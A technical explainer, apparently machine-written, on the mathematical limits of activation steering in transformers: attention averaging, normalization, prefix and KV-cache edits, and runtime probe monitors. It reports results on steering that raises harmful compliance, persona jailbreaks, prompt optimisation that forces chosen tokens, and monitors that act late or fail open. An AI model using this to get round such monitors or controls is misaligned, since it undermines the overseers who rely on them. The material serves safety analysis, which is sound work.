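# Architectural limits on how far an activation edit can push a transformer

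## Activation edits and what it means to bound them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of thousands of numbers for each token in the text so far, updates these vectors in a stack of layers, and turns the last token's final vector into probabilities for the next token. These vectors are the model's activations.

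An activation edit is any change to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. Researchers have used edits to switch refusals on and off and to reduce hallucination and flattery. Serving software now supports them too. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for the serving engine vLLM, lets an operator set the vector, layers and coefficient separately for each request.

An operator can add a vector a thousand times longer than the activation it modifies. But several parts of the transformer average, rescale or cap their inputs, so a huge edit does not necessarily have a huge effect. Calling the effect "limited" can be any of at least four different claims, and how much safety follows depends on which one is true.

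### One block, from residual stream to logits

Let $d$ be the number of coordinates in each vector, and $x_i$ the vector at token position $i$ as it enters a block. Every layer adds its output to this running vector, the residual stream. In the common "pre-norm" arrangement, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write out in full, a block computes

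$$u_j = N_1(x_j)\ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad y_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(u_1,\dots,u_i), \qquad x_i^{+} = y_i + \mathrm{MLP}(N_2(y_i)).$$

The block normalizes, runs attention and adds the result, then normalizes again, runs the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and adds that result. The output $x_i^{+}$ enters the next block.

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are normalization layers. The most common kind in recent models is RMSNorm,

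$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|},$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$, $\gamma$ is a learned vector of gains and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. LayerNorm, the older kind, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates and at the end adds a learned offset. Both include a tiny constant in the denominator, so that the model never divides by zero.

Attention is the only place where positions exchange information. One attention head computes

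$$\mathrm{Attn}(u_1,\dots,u_i) = W_O \sum_{j\le i} p_{ij}\, W_V u_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q u_i)\cdot(W_K u_j)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The vectors $W_Q u_i$, $W_K u_j$ and $W_V u_j$ are the query, key and value, and $k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The $W$'s are learned matrices. The weights $p_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. A real layer runs several heads and adds their outputs. The MLP works on each position separately. In its simplest form it is $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 u + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed function applied to each coordinate, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

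After the last block, the model computes $z_i = W_U N_f(x_i)$, where $N_f$ is a final normalization and $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The entries of $z_i$ are the logits. As in attention, softmax exponentiates them and divides by the total, which here gives next-token probabilities.

A branch here means an attention or MLP layer together with the normalization in front of it. The final residual stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all branches. A vector added halfway through the network stays in that sum and also changes the input to every later branch. The details vary by model family. Gemma 2, for example, also normalizes after each attention and MLP layer (Vu and Nguyen, 2025, *Angular Steering*).

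### The kinds of edit

The most common edit adds a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v.$$

Researchers usually obtain $v$ by running the model on two sets of prompts, one that shows the target trait and one that does not, and subtracting the average activations. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes everything downstream as one function $F$, from the edited state to the logits, with the context and all other states held fixed. The edit affects the input to $F$ only through the product $\alpha v$. Keeping the two factors separate is still useful because a researcher can choose the right direction $v$ but the wrong strength $\alpha$.

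A second edit removes a direction instead of adding one. With $\hat v$ of length one,

$$x \leftarrow x - (\hat v\cdot x)\,\hat v.$$

This edit has no strength to tune, and it can never move the state further than the state's own length.

Clamping acts only when a component leaves its usual range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) clamps the component of the residual stream along a direction $v$ that separates the model's default assistant character from other personas:

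$$x \leftarrow x - v\,\min(v\cdot x - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here too $v$ must have length one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies. Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 5. A state whose component along $v$ is 7 stays unchanged, while a state whose component is 2 has $3v$ added to it, which raises the component to 5.

The last kind of edit changes the model's memory of earlier tokens. During generation the model stores the keys and values of past positions, the KV cache, so that it need not recompute them. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, change one position of this cache once, after the model has read the prompt:

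$$K \leftarrow K + c_K S_K, \qquad V \leftarrow V + c_V S_V,$$

where $S_K$ and $S_V$ are steering vectors for keys and values and $c_K$, $c_V$ their strengths. The two halves do different work. A changed value alters what attention averages, and a changed key alters the weights of the average. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) tried arithmetic on both; with keys included, coherence fell to 27% at strength 1, and the experiments went on with values alone.

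### Monitors

A runtime monitor reads activations during generation, usually with a probe, a small classifier that in the simplest case computes $w\cdot x + b$ and compares the score with a threshold. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network represents, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their later use in active safety monitoring.

A monitor that only reads activations leaves the logits and the generated text unchanged. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for running probes on live traffic, separates probes that only observe from those that can intervene. An asynchronous probe observes from a queue beside the generation path. An inline probe returns continue, flag or abort, and only abort affects what the user receives. Even an abort takes effect late, because vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for aborted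 requests, so at least one more token usually appears. An operator can also put a time limit on the inline probe, and must then choose whether the request continues unchecked (fail open) or stops (fail closed) when time runs out.

When a monitor triggers an edit, any limit on the edit also limits the monitor's effect on the model. The clamping formula above is the simplest example, since it computes $v\cdot x$, compares it with $\tau$ and corrects the state in a single line.

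### Four claims about the same edit

Write $G(\delta)$ for some output of interest, perhaps a later state or the logits, when the edit adds $\delta$ to an activation.

A *range claim* puts $G(\delta)$ in a fixed set however large $\delta$ is, for instance $\|G(\delta)\| \le B$ for every $\delta$.

A *sensitivity claim* makes the change in the output at most proportional to the change in the edit. The factor is the Lipschitz constant, which Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, define on a set $S$ as

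$$\mathrm{Lip}_S(G) = \sup_{\delta \ne \delta' \in S} \frac{\|G(\delta)-G(\delta')\|}{\|\delta-\delta'\|}.$$

The Lipschitz constant of $G$ on $S$ is the largest factor by which $G$ stretches the distance between two points of $S$. The constant is global if $S$ contains every possible input and local if $S$ is some smaller stated region. A function can have a finite local constant without having a finite global one. For example, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite constant over unbounded inputs.

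A *reachability claim* concerns the reachable set, which *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines using control theory. Given a starting prompt $x_0$, a set $\mathcal U$ of allowed interventions and $t$ steps, the reachable set contains every output value that some sequence of $t$ interventions from $\mathcal U$ can produce. It therefore depends on what $\mathcal U$ allows. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) allows only prompts and shows that a steered state is almost surely one that no prompt produces. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) allows arbitrary input vectors and shows that a pre-norm block is then surjective, meaning that every output vector has some input that yields it. The two results are compatible because prompts form a discrete set, while vectors form a continuous one. A sentence may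 also be reachable even when a particular state is not, since many different states lead to the same next token.

A *behaviour claim* says that a named behaviour does or does not occur. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) makes such claims precise for very small networks. If an output $g_A(x)$ is positive exactly when the network exercises skill $A$, then an edit has removed the skill on a region $R$ when $g_A(x)\le 0$ for every $x$ in $R$. A certificate is a proof of such a statement for every point of the region, and the certified radius is how far the region can be enlarged before the proof fails. The paper objects to an earlier method that bounds how far an edit moves the outputs, because an edit can move them a lot without removing the skill, or move them only a little and still damage something else. The paper's own method needs a rule that decides whether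 the skill is present, such as "the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks", and nobody has such a rule for most harms that people worry about.

A two-dimensional toy model shows how these claims differ. Its state is $x=(x_1,x_2)$, which is normalized to $n = x/\|x\|$, a point on the unit circle. Its vocabulary has two tokens, "refuse" with logit $n_1$ and "comply" with logit $-n_1$, and the model writes the more likely one.

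The range claim holds because no edit, however large, moves a logit outside $[-1,1]$. This also means that neither token can have a probability above 88%. At $x=(0.01,\,0)$, the model refuses with probability 88%. Adding $\delta=(-0.02,\,0)$ changes the state to $(-0.01,\,0)$ and swaps the two logits, so the model complies with probability 88%. The behaviour claim "the model refuses under every edit" is therefore false. This edit has length 0.02 but moves the normalized vector by 2, a factor of 100. From a starting length of 0.0001, the factor would be 10,000. Because it grows without limit as the starting length shrinks, no global Lipschitz constant exists, and the sensitivity claim also fails. Among states of length at least 10, however, the constant is only 0.1, and flipping the answer from $(10,\,0)$ takes an edit longer than 10. The reachability claim that no edit brings the normalized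 vector to $(0.5,\,0)$ is true but not useful, because both behaviours occur on the circle.

Real normalization layers have the small constant in the denominator. If the toy divides by $\sqrt{\|x\|^2+10^{-6}}$ instead, its global Lipschitz constant is finite, at 1,000. But two normalized vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the resulting bound excludes nothing for any edit longer than 0.002. A bound that is true but too loose to rule out anything of interest is called vacuous. Vacuous bounds are a practical problem in neural network verification. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) notes that the methods that scale best approximate the network's nonlinear parts, and that their bounds on larger models are too loose to use.

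A bounded Lipschitz constant also doesn't guarantee a bounded range. Plain addition, $x+\delta$, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and an unbounded range, and the residual stream on its own behaves this way.

### What makes a limit architectural

Some properties follow from the form of the computation alone. The attention weights are positive and sum to one for any $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so a head always outputs a weighted average of values (multiplied by $W_O$). Other properties also depend on a few sizes that can be read from the model file. For example, an RMSNorm output has length at most $\sqrt d$ times the largest gain in $\gamma$. With $d=4096$ and a largest gain of 2, this bound is 128 for every prompt and every upstream edit. The length of a value vector is then at most 128 times the largest factor by which $W_V$ stretches a vector. Both kinds of property count as architectural here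 because neither depends on the prompts tested.

Some of Jiang and Haghtalab's theorems hold for almost all weights of an architecture, meaning all but a set of measure zero. They cannot hold for all weights, since a network whose weights are all zero may compute a constant. Training is very unlikely to produce weights in the exceptional set, but the theorems alone do not rule it out for a particular model.

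*The Assistant Axis* reports a test of clamping on 1,100 pairs of persona-based jailbreak prompts and harmful questions. The best setting cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability benchmarks. That setting came from a search over thresholds and layer ranges, which settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The result is useful, but the reduction for another model or set of prompts can't be derived from the clamping formula.

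### Why prompts cannot stand in for a proof

People who deploy edits for safety have a particular reason to want more than test scores, because edits have unintended side effects. An operator who steers for politeness may not think to test whether the model will help with weapons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models in random directions and saw compliance with harmful requests rise from 0% to between 2% and 27%. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, likewise found a trade-off between controllability and safety.

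More testing helps only up to a point. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, and Uddin and colleagues prove, for their class of small networks, that no finite deterministic black-box test can certify that an edit removed a skill. Random sampling gives a statistical guarantee. By Cheng and colleagues' theorem, if we sort outputs into 10 bins, 528 independent samples are enough to hit every bin whose probability is at least 1%, with 95% confidence. We can then call the empty bins unreachable, in the sense that each has a probability below 1% under the input distribution we sampled. This guarantee doesn't cover someone looking for a jailbreak, because they don't draw their prompts from that distribution.

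Test results can also shift when nobody has deliberately changed the system. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that probes give stable verdicts on a fixed text when batch size and numerical precision vary. The text that the model generates does vary with them, however, so a monitor that reads generated tokens receives different input. A limit that follows from the attention weights summing to one holds for any generated text, up to rounding error, and for any strength $\alpha$, whether it is set by the operator or by a misfiring controller.

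## Attention as averaging: how much one edited position can change

An edit at one position can affect another only through attention, where each head averages values. Fix the position that does the reading, drop its index, and write $v_j$ for the value at position $j$. Before the multiplication by $W_O$, the average is

$$o=\sum_j p_j v_j.$$

The output $o$ therefore lies in the convex hull of the values, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For three values in a plane, the hull is the triangle with those values at its corners.

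The output $o$ is therefore never longer than the longest value vector. An edit that changes only queries and keys doesn't change the hull, so it can't move the output further than the hull's diameter, $D=\max_{j,k}\|v_j-v_k\|$. This limit on the output's range holds for edits of any size.

In the earlier example, normalization kept every value vector shorter than 128 times the largest stretch of $W_V$, so $D$ is at most 256 times that stretch. This bound applies to edits to the residual stream, because normalization is applied between the edit and $W_V$. Edits to the KV cache happen after normalization, so an operator can write a value vector of any length into the cache, and the hull extends to include it.

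An attention layer sums its heads' outputs, so changes to those outputs add up too. If 32 heads each move by 0.2, and no head's $W_O$ lengthens any vector, the layer's output moves by at most 6.4.

### Changing a value, changing a weight, removing a token

If an edit replaces $v_j$ with $v_j+\delta$ and leaves all the attention weights unchanged, the output moves by exactly $p_j\delta$. *ReasonCache* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to justify a way of saving memory when a model repeats itself while reasoning, by reusing cached blocks from earlier, similar steps. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, this lowered average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 68.6% to 66.5%. Reusing arbitrary blocks instead, for about the same memory saving, lowered it to 36.7%. So for a cache edit to be harmless, the replacements have to be close to the originals, even when the attention weights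 are small.

If an edit adds the same $\delta$ to the values at several positions, the output moves by $\delta$ times the combined attention weight on those positions. Steering often adds one vector at every position, in which case the combined weight is 1 and averaging does not shrink the shift.

Now suppose the values stay fixed and only token $j$'s score changes, which takes its weight from $a$ to $a'$. The other tokens keep their proportions to one another. Let $r$ be their weighted average, so that $o = a v_j + (1-a)r$. The output moves by

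$$(a'-a)(v_j-r),$$

which has length at most $|a'-a|\,D$. If $v_j$ happens to equal $r$, the weight can change as much as it likes without any effect. Shahbazi, Thrash and Kolouri (2026), in *OVAL*, rely on this when they compress cached keys. They show that for a block of $m$ tokens with nearly uniform attention, small score changes $e_t$ move the block's output by roughly $\frac1m\sum_t e_t\,(v_t-\bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the block's average value. Compressing the keys well enough to preserve the scores is therefore not the same as preserving the output.

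Removing token $j$ is the case $a'=0$. The output moves by

$$a(r-v_j)=\frac{a}{1-a}\,(o-v_j).$$

*PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) uses the right-hand form to decide which cached tokens a model can drop, since $a$, $o$ and $v_j$ are all available during a run. The factor $a/(1-a)$ is 9 when $a=0.9$ and grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1. But $o$ moves towards $v_j$ at the same time, and the left-hand form shows that the product never exceeds $aD$.

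With this rule and a tenth of the usual cache, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 95.7% of its accuracy on RULER, a long-context benchmark, at 16,000 tokens. Most tokens in a long prompt evidently have little effect on any one answer. But the heads that matter change during a run. Go and Park ranked heads by how strongly each one focused on a single context position over a whole response. A ranking taken at the last prompt token had a correlation of only 0.58 with that reference, and one taken a step later had a correlation of 0.77. Each new token brings a new query and new weights, so a value of $p_j$ measured at the end of the prompt is weak evidence of its value over the next thousand steps.

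### When the edited token gains weight

The bound $p_j\|\delta\|$ is easy to misuse, because an edit to the residual stream doesn't leave the weights alone. Keys and values come from the same normalized vector, so the edit changes both. The combined movement is

$$(a'-a)(v_j-r)+a'\delta,\qquad a'=\frac{a\,e^{\Delta}}{1-a+a\,e^{\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the token's score.

Suppose a token has weight 0.02 and its value is edited by a vector of length 10. If the token's score doesn't change, the output moves by 0.2. If the same edit also raises the score by 5, the weight becomes $0.02\times148/(0.98+0.02\times148)\approx0.75$. The value edit then moves the output by 7.5, nearly 40 times the 0.2 given by the first bound, and the shift of attention adds at most 0.73 times the distance between $v_j$ and $r$.

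A first-order estimate doesn't help much here. The slope of the weight is $a(1-a)=0.0196$ per unit of score, so a score rise of 5 gives a predicted new weight of 0.12. A rise of 5 isn't extreme. With 128-dimensional keys and a query of length 20, shifting the key by 2.8 along the query is enough to produce it.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) show in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, even with this coupling, editing one existing token can sometimes reproduce what a head would output if a new token were added to the prompt. Let $A$ and $A'$ be the exponentiated scores of the existing token and the new one. The edit has to give the existing token a score of $\log(A+A')$ and a value equal to the average of the two tokens' values, weighted by $A$ and $A'$. Moving the existing token's vector part of the way towards the new token's vector gives the right value. The score then needs a separate adjustment, along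 a direction that $W_V$ maps to zero but that changes the score. They prove that an exact match exists if there is such a direction.

That condition is mild, because a value matrix that maps 4,096 coordinates to 128 sends at least 3,968 independent directions to zero. But the result covers only one head and one query, with the rest of the context fixed, and it assumes the key and value matrices are applied directly to the hidden states, without normalization. For other queries the match can fail, and the error grows at most linearly with the query's distance from the set of queries where the match is exact.

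Across four models and five tasks, steering over a short span, sometimes just the final prompt token, often kept much of the behavioural control that steering throughout generation provides, and it damaged general capabilities less. So an operator restricted to one position can still have large effects.

Edits that change only the values avoid the coupling, at least in the head where they happen, and can still change behaviour a great deal. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompts whose system instruction conflicts with the user's, such as "answer in English" against "answer in French". Their method, V-Steer, finds the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system instruction to the first output token. In those heads, it scales up the cached values of the system instruction and scales down those of the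 user's. In one setting, Llama-3.1-70B followed the system instruction in 4.9% of conflicts before the edit and 92.0% after.

Within an edited head, this didn't require any single attention weight to change. Many positions in many heads each contributed a bounded amount in a consistent direction, and later layers computed their own queries from the result. The hull isn't an obstacle either, because a scaled-up value can lie outside the original hull. The same scaling can favor either instruction. In a second test, where both instructions came from the user but claimed different levels of authority, Zeng and colleagues used it to weaken the more authoritative one. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with that instruction fell from 42.1% to 14.9%.

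### Adding a prefix

An operator can also leave the existing tokens alone and put new key-value pairs in front of them. Prefix tuning trains such pairs while the model's weights stay frozen. Let $C$ be the content tokens, $P$ the prefix, and $Z(\cdot)$ the sum of the exponentiated scores over a set of tokens. The numerator and denominator of attention are both plain sums over tokens, so they split into a part from $P$ and a part from $C$:

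$$\mathrm{Attn}(P\cup C)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Attn}(C)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Attn}(P),\qquad \lambda=\frac{Z(P)}{Z(P)+Z(C)}.$$

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He et al., 2021) derived this identity, and Petrov et al. (2023) drew the main consequence from it. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) restates both as parts of one theorem. The prefix multiplies every content weight by the same factor, $1-\lambda$, so if the head gave one word three times the weight of another, it still does. The output moves in a straight line towards the average of the prefix values and covers a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance.

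The prefix's share of the attention weight, $\lambda$, depends on the length of the context. If all content tokens have score 0 and ten prefix tokens have score 5, the prefix takes 60% of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1.5% in a context of 100,000. $\lambda$ also depends on the query, so the same prefix can take most of the weight at one position and almost none at another.

This limit holds only within one layer, compared with the same layer without its prefix. A prefix in layer 1 changes what layer 2 receives, so layer 2 computes different queries, keys and values for the content. Relative to the unmodified model, the proportions are preserved only in the lowest layer that has a prefix. The atlas includes this caveat and cites a later proof by Petrov and colleagues that prefix-tuning a pretrained transformer can approximate arbitrary functions.

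Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute the practical importance people had given the result. A popular explanation for prefix tuning's poor performance on modern models was that it can't reshape attention patterns. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, took the attention weights in the final layer, discarded those on the prefix and rescaled the rest to sum to one. The rescaled pattern differed from the original, whereas the two would match exactly if only that layer had a prefix. They also compared the tuned Qwen model's hidden states at the 18th layer with the base model's, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical representations. Prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 tokens gave 0.88, 0.82 and 0.80, while LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, gave 0.998.

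The attention maps come from one example per dataset. The similarity index measures hidden states, which a prefix can shift even when attention proportions stay the same, so it is weaker evidence about attention than the paper takes it to be. Still, given the theorem's scope, one would expect deep models to escape the one-layer limit. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to $\lambda$ instead, because a long prefix crowds out the user's input and a short one has little effect. This trade-off is probably more useful for safety, because it applies in every layer to anything that works by adding tokens, including a system prompt.

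### The Self-Attention Control Theorem

The prefix identity gives the output that a particular prefix produces. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues asked which outputs no prefix can produce in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023).

Their theorem concerns one self-attention layer without a causal mask. The layer receives $m$ fixed token vectors, each of length at most $M_x$. A controller chooses $c$ additional vectors, each of length at most $M_u$, and wants the layer to output $y_i^*$ at each fixed position $i$. Let $y_i$ be the output without the controller, and $y_i^{\perp}$ the part of it perpendicular to $y_i^*$. The desired output is unreachable if, for any position $i$,

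$$\|y_i^{\perp}\|>c\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_V M_u,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_Q\sigma_K M_uM_x}{\sqrt{k}},\qquad g_i=\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{s_{ij}}.$$

Here $\sigma_Q$, $\sigma_K$ and $\sigma_V$ are the largest factors by which the query, key and value matrices stretch a vector, $k$ is again the number of key coordinates, and $g_i$ runs over only the fixed tokens.

The proof uses the prefix identity, which gives the output at position $i$ as $(1-\lambda)y_i+\lambda w$ when the controller's vectors are in place. Here $w$ is an average of the controller's values and has length at most $\sigma_VM_u$. To reach $y_i^*$, the perpendicular parts must cancel, so $(1-\lambda)\|y_i^{\perp}\|\le\lambda\,\sigma_VM_u$. The ratio $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ equals the sum of the controller's exponentiated scores divided by $g_i$. Each score is at most $\alpha$, so the ratio is at most $c\,e^{\alpha}/g_i$. The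 controller therefore can't cancel $y_i^\perp$ if $\|y_i^\perp\|$ is above the threshold.

Whether the theorem excludes anything depends on the exponential. Suppose there are 1,000 fixed tokens with scores of 0, and all values have length at most 10. With $\alpha=3$, one control token can cancel a perpendicular part of at most 0.2, which is a severe restriction. Fifty control tokens raise this threshold to 10, and the theorem no longer excludes anything. With $\alpha=10$, the threshold is already 220 for a single control token.

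A second difficulty with applying the theorem to a language model is that it treats the $m$ vectors as fixed. In a deep model, this is true only in the first layer, because the prompt has changed the vectors by the second. So the theorem can't be extended to a whole network by applying it to each layer in turn.

The same paper also tests whole models, though these experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. An optimizer searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely continuation of a Wikipedia passage when placed before it. It succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time when the target was among the model's 75 likeliest tokens. For targets drawn at random from the vocabulary, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Prompts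 of four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

These rates are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. If prompts of ten ordinary tokens have this much influence over the next token, edits that can insert arbitrary vectors should have at least as much. The theorem's unreachable set exists, but nothing here suggests that it contains the outputs a safety team wants to exclude.

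### Dilution in long contexts

With 100,000 tokens sharing a total weight of 1, the average token gets a hundred-thousandth. It is tempting to conclude that one edited token in a long context can't matter. To prove it one needs a limit on the scores. If every score lies between $-B$ and $B$, a token has its largest weight when its own score is $B$ and all the others are $-B$:

$$p_j\le\frac{e^{2B}}{e^{2B}+n-1}\le\frac{e^{2B}}{n}.$$

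| Score limit $B$ | Largest weight, $n=1{,}000$ | $n=100{,}000$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 18.1% | 2.2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

This guarantee is useful with $B=2$, but with $B=10$ and 100,000 tokens, the simpler bound $e^{2B}/n$ is about 4,850, which doesn't constrain the weight because it can't exceed 1. The context would need nearly 50 billion tokens to bring the bound down to 1%.

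An operator can prove a value for $B$ from the fact that a score is at most the query's length times the key's length, divided by $\sqrt{k}$. If the normalized input has length at most 128, the query and key matrices stretch vectors by a factor of at most 1, and $k=128$, then $B=128^2/\sqrt{128}\approx1{,}448$. Normalizing the query and key separately as well, with gains of 1, lowers $B$ to $\sqrt{128}\approx11.3$, which is still too large to give a useful limit for any context length in use today. Typical scores may be much smaller, but they are measured on particular prompts, and an edit could raise scores above the measured values.

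Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that, for an input of length $n$, exchanging one symbol other than the last changes a softmax transformer's activation at the last position by at most $O(1/n)$. Such a model therefore can't stay confident on long inputs when one symbol decides the answer. The standard example is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit flips the answer, but the model's output barely changes when the string is long, so its predictions drift towards chance. The constant in $O(1/n)$ depends on the weight matrices, and the table shows how large a constant of this kind can be even for one head.

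Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, examined how much of a limitation this is. One of their examples is a transformer that decides whether a string of $n$ symbols starts with a 1. A head gives the first symbol a score of $s$ and every other symbol a score of 0, so the first symbol has weight $e^{s}/(e^{s}+n-1)$. The sign of the head's output gives the correct answer at every length, but the model's confidence falls as $n$ grows. With $s=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, the model assigns the correct answer a probability of about 50.03%.

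Then they add layer normalization and one more layer that cancels everything in the activation except the decision signal $x$ and its negative, which leaves the vector $(x,-x,0,\dots,0)$. Normalization rescales this to $(\pm\sqrt{d/2},\mp\sqrt{d/2},0,\dots,0)$, however small $x$ was. This removes the dilution, and they prove that the model's cross-entropy can be made arbitrarily small at every length. Hahn's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every position-wise function has a finite Lipschitz constant, and normalization doesn't have one unless a small constant is added to its denominator. With that constant, normalization only partly removes the dilution. In their experiments, the cross-entropy improved but still grew with length.

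Normalization can amplify an edit that attention has diluted, but the constructed example that shows this depends on first cancelling the rest of the activation. A trained model's residual stream usually carries much more than the diluted signal, and normalization rescales all of it together. Normalization therefore doesn't necessarily amplify a small edit in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where it does.

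Chiang and Cholak also tried multiplying all scores by $\log n$, because trained transformers had trouble generalizing to longer strings even on the first-symbol task. The weight of the first symbol becomes $n^{s}/(n^{s}+n-1)$, which tends to 1 whenever $s>1$. The change helped on that task and in machine translation. It removes dilution, so the guarantee in the table doesn't apply to models that use it.

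In any architecture with a residual stream, attention does not dilute a vector added at the position about to produce the next token, because the vector stays in that position's own stream without being averaged. This is why Hahn's result excludes the last symbol.

### Attention variants that keep or lose the average

Many current models don't use the plain head described so far, and the guarantees depend on the head's formula. A general head outputs $o=\sum_j c_jv_j$, which is at most $\sum_j|c_j|$ times as long as the longest value vector. This bound depends on whether the coefficients can be negative and what they add up to.

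| Kind of head | Coefficients | Longest output, if no value is longer than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | positive, sum to 1 | 1 |
| Learned sink or softmax-plus-one | positive, sum to less than 1 | 1 |
| Softmax with a sigmoid output gate | as softmax, then each output coordinate shrinks | 1 |
| Differential attention with coefficient $\beta>0$ | either sign, sum to $1-\beta$ | $1+\beta$ |
| Linear attention, normalized, nonnegative features | nonnegative, sum to 1 | 1 |
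| Linear attention, not normalized | any | no limit |

Grouped-query attention belongs in the first row because each query head still computes an ordinary average. But several query heads share one set of keys and values, so a single edit to the cache reaches every head in the group. Go and Park note that most open-weight models now use grouped-query attention, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen.

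Methods that read only part of the cache still average over tokens, but over fewer of them. OVAL scores blocks of 32 tokens and attends to the highest-scoring ones, so the $n$ in the dilution bound is the number of tokens selected, which can be far below the context length. Selection also means that a token's weight can jump from zero to a positive value when an edit to its key pushes its block into the selected set.

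A learned sink adds a positive term to the softmax denominator with no value attached, and softmax-plus-one adds the constant 1. Both act like an extra token whose value is zero, so the output lies in the convex hull of the values and the origin. The formulas for changing or removing a token still hold if they include this extra token. The weak point also remains, because raising a token's score by 5 still increases its weight from 0.02 to 0.75, even if the sink held most of the remaining weight.

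An output gate multiplies each coordinate of $o$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the reading position. Different coordinates shrink by different amounts, so the result can leave the hull, though it can't be longer than $o$. An edit at the reading position can therefore also act by changing the gate. Opening a gate from 0.01 to 1 makes everything that passes through it 100 times larger, including the effect of an edit elsewhere in the context.

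Differential attention computes two softmax averages and subtracts $\beta$ times the second from the first, so its output can fall outside the convex hull of the values. For example, if two tokens have values 1 and 3 and $\beta=0.8$, the output can be $1-0.8\times3=-1.4$, though its range is still bounded.

Linear attention replaces the exponential $e^{s_j}$ with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_j)$ for some fixed function $\phi$. When the features are nonnegative and the head divides by their total, the output is still an average, and it is less sensitive to key edits than softmax attention. With $\phi$ equal to ReLU, doubling a key that has weight 0.02 raises the weight to 0.039, and raising it to 0.75 requires a key about 150 times as long. Without the division, the output is unbounded, because the token's contribution grows in proportion to the length of its key and other tokens don't dilute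 it.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect on a model that started with ordinary softmax heads. Wang and colleagues modify prefix tuning by taking the prefix out of the softmax and adding $\phi(q)^{\top}M$ to the head's output, where $M$ is a trained matrix. This removes the competition between prefix and input, and the method beat ordinary prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points over six few-shot settings. The head's output is also no longer confined to the hull, since $M$ can be of any size. Anyone relying on the averaging property therefore has to check the attention formula in every layer of the deployed model, including any loaded adapters.

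## Normalization layers: limits on later layers and saturation of large edits

Normalization guarantees the maximum length of value vectors that the limits on attention relied on. It also limits how strongly every later layer can respond to an edit. In a pre-norm model, each attention or MLP layer receives a normalized vector, so its input is practically the same whether the residual stream has length 100 or length 100,000, as long as the direction is the same. The edit itself stays in the stream at full size.

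### The branch bound

An RMSNorm output is never longer than $\max_k|\gamma_k|\,\sqrt d$, because the vector has length at most $\sqrt d$ before the gains $\gamma_k$ multiply its coordinates. For LayerNorm, the length of the learned offset is added to this bound.

The input to an MLP therefore always lies in a closed ball of fixed radius. An MLP is a continuous function, so the length of its output has a maximum on this ball, which is the branch bound $M$. This argument doesn't give the size of $M$, which depends on the MLP's weights and activation function. A mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs (experts), isn't continuous, because its output can jump when the routing changes. But each expert's output is bounded, and the layer combines finitely many of them with bounded weights, so the layer's output is bounded too.

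For attention, averaging gives a formula that holds for any context length:

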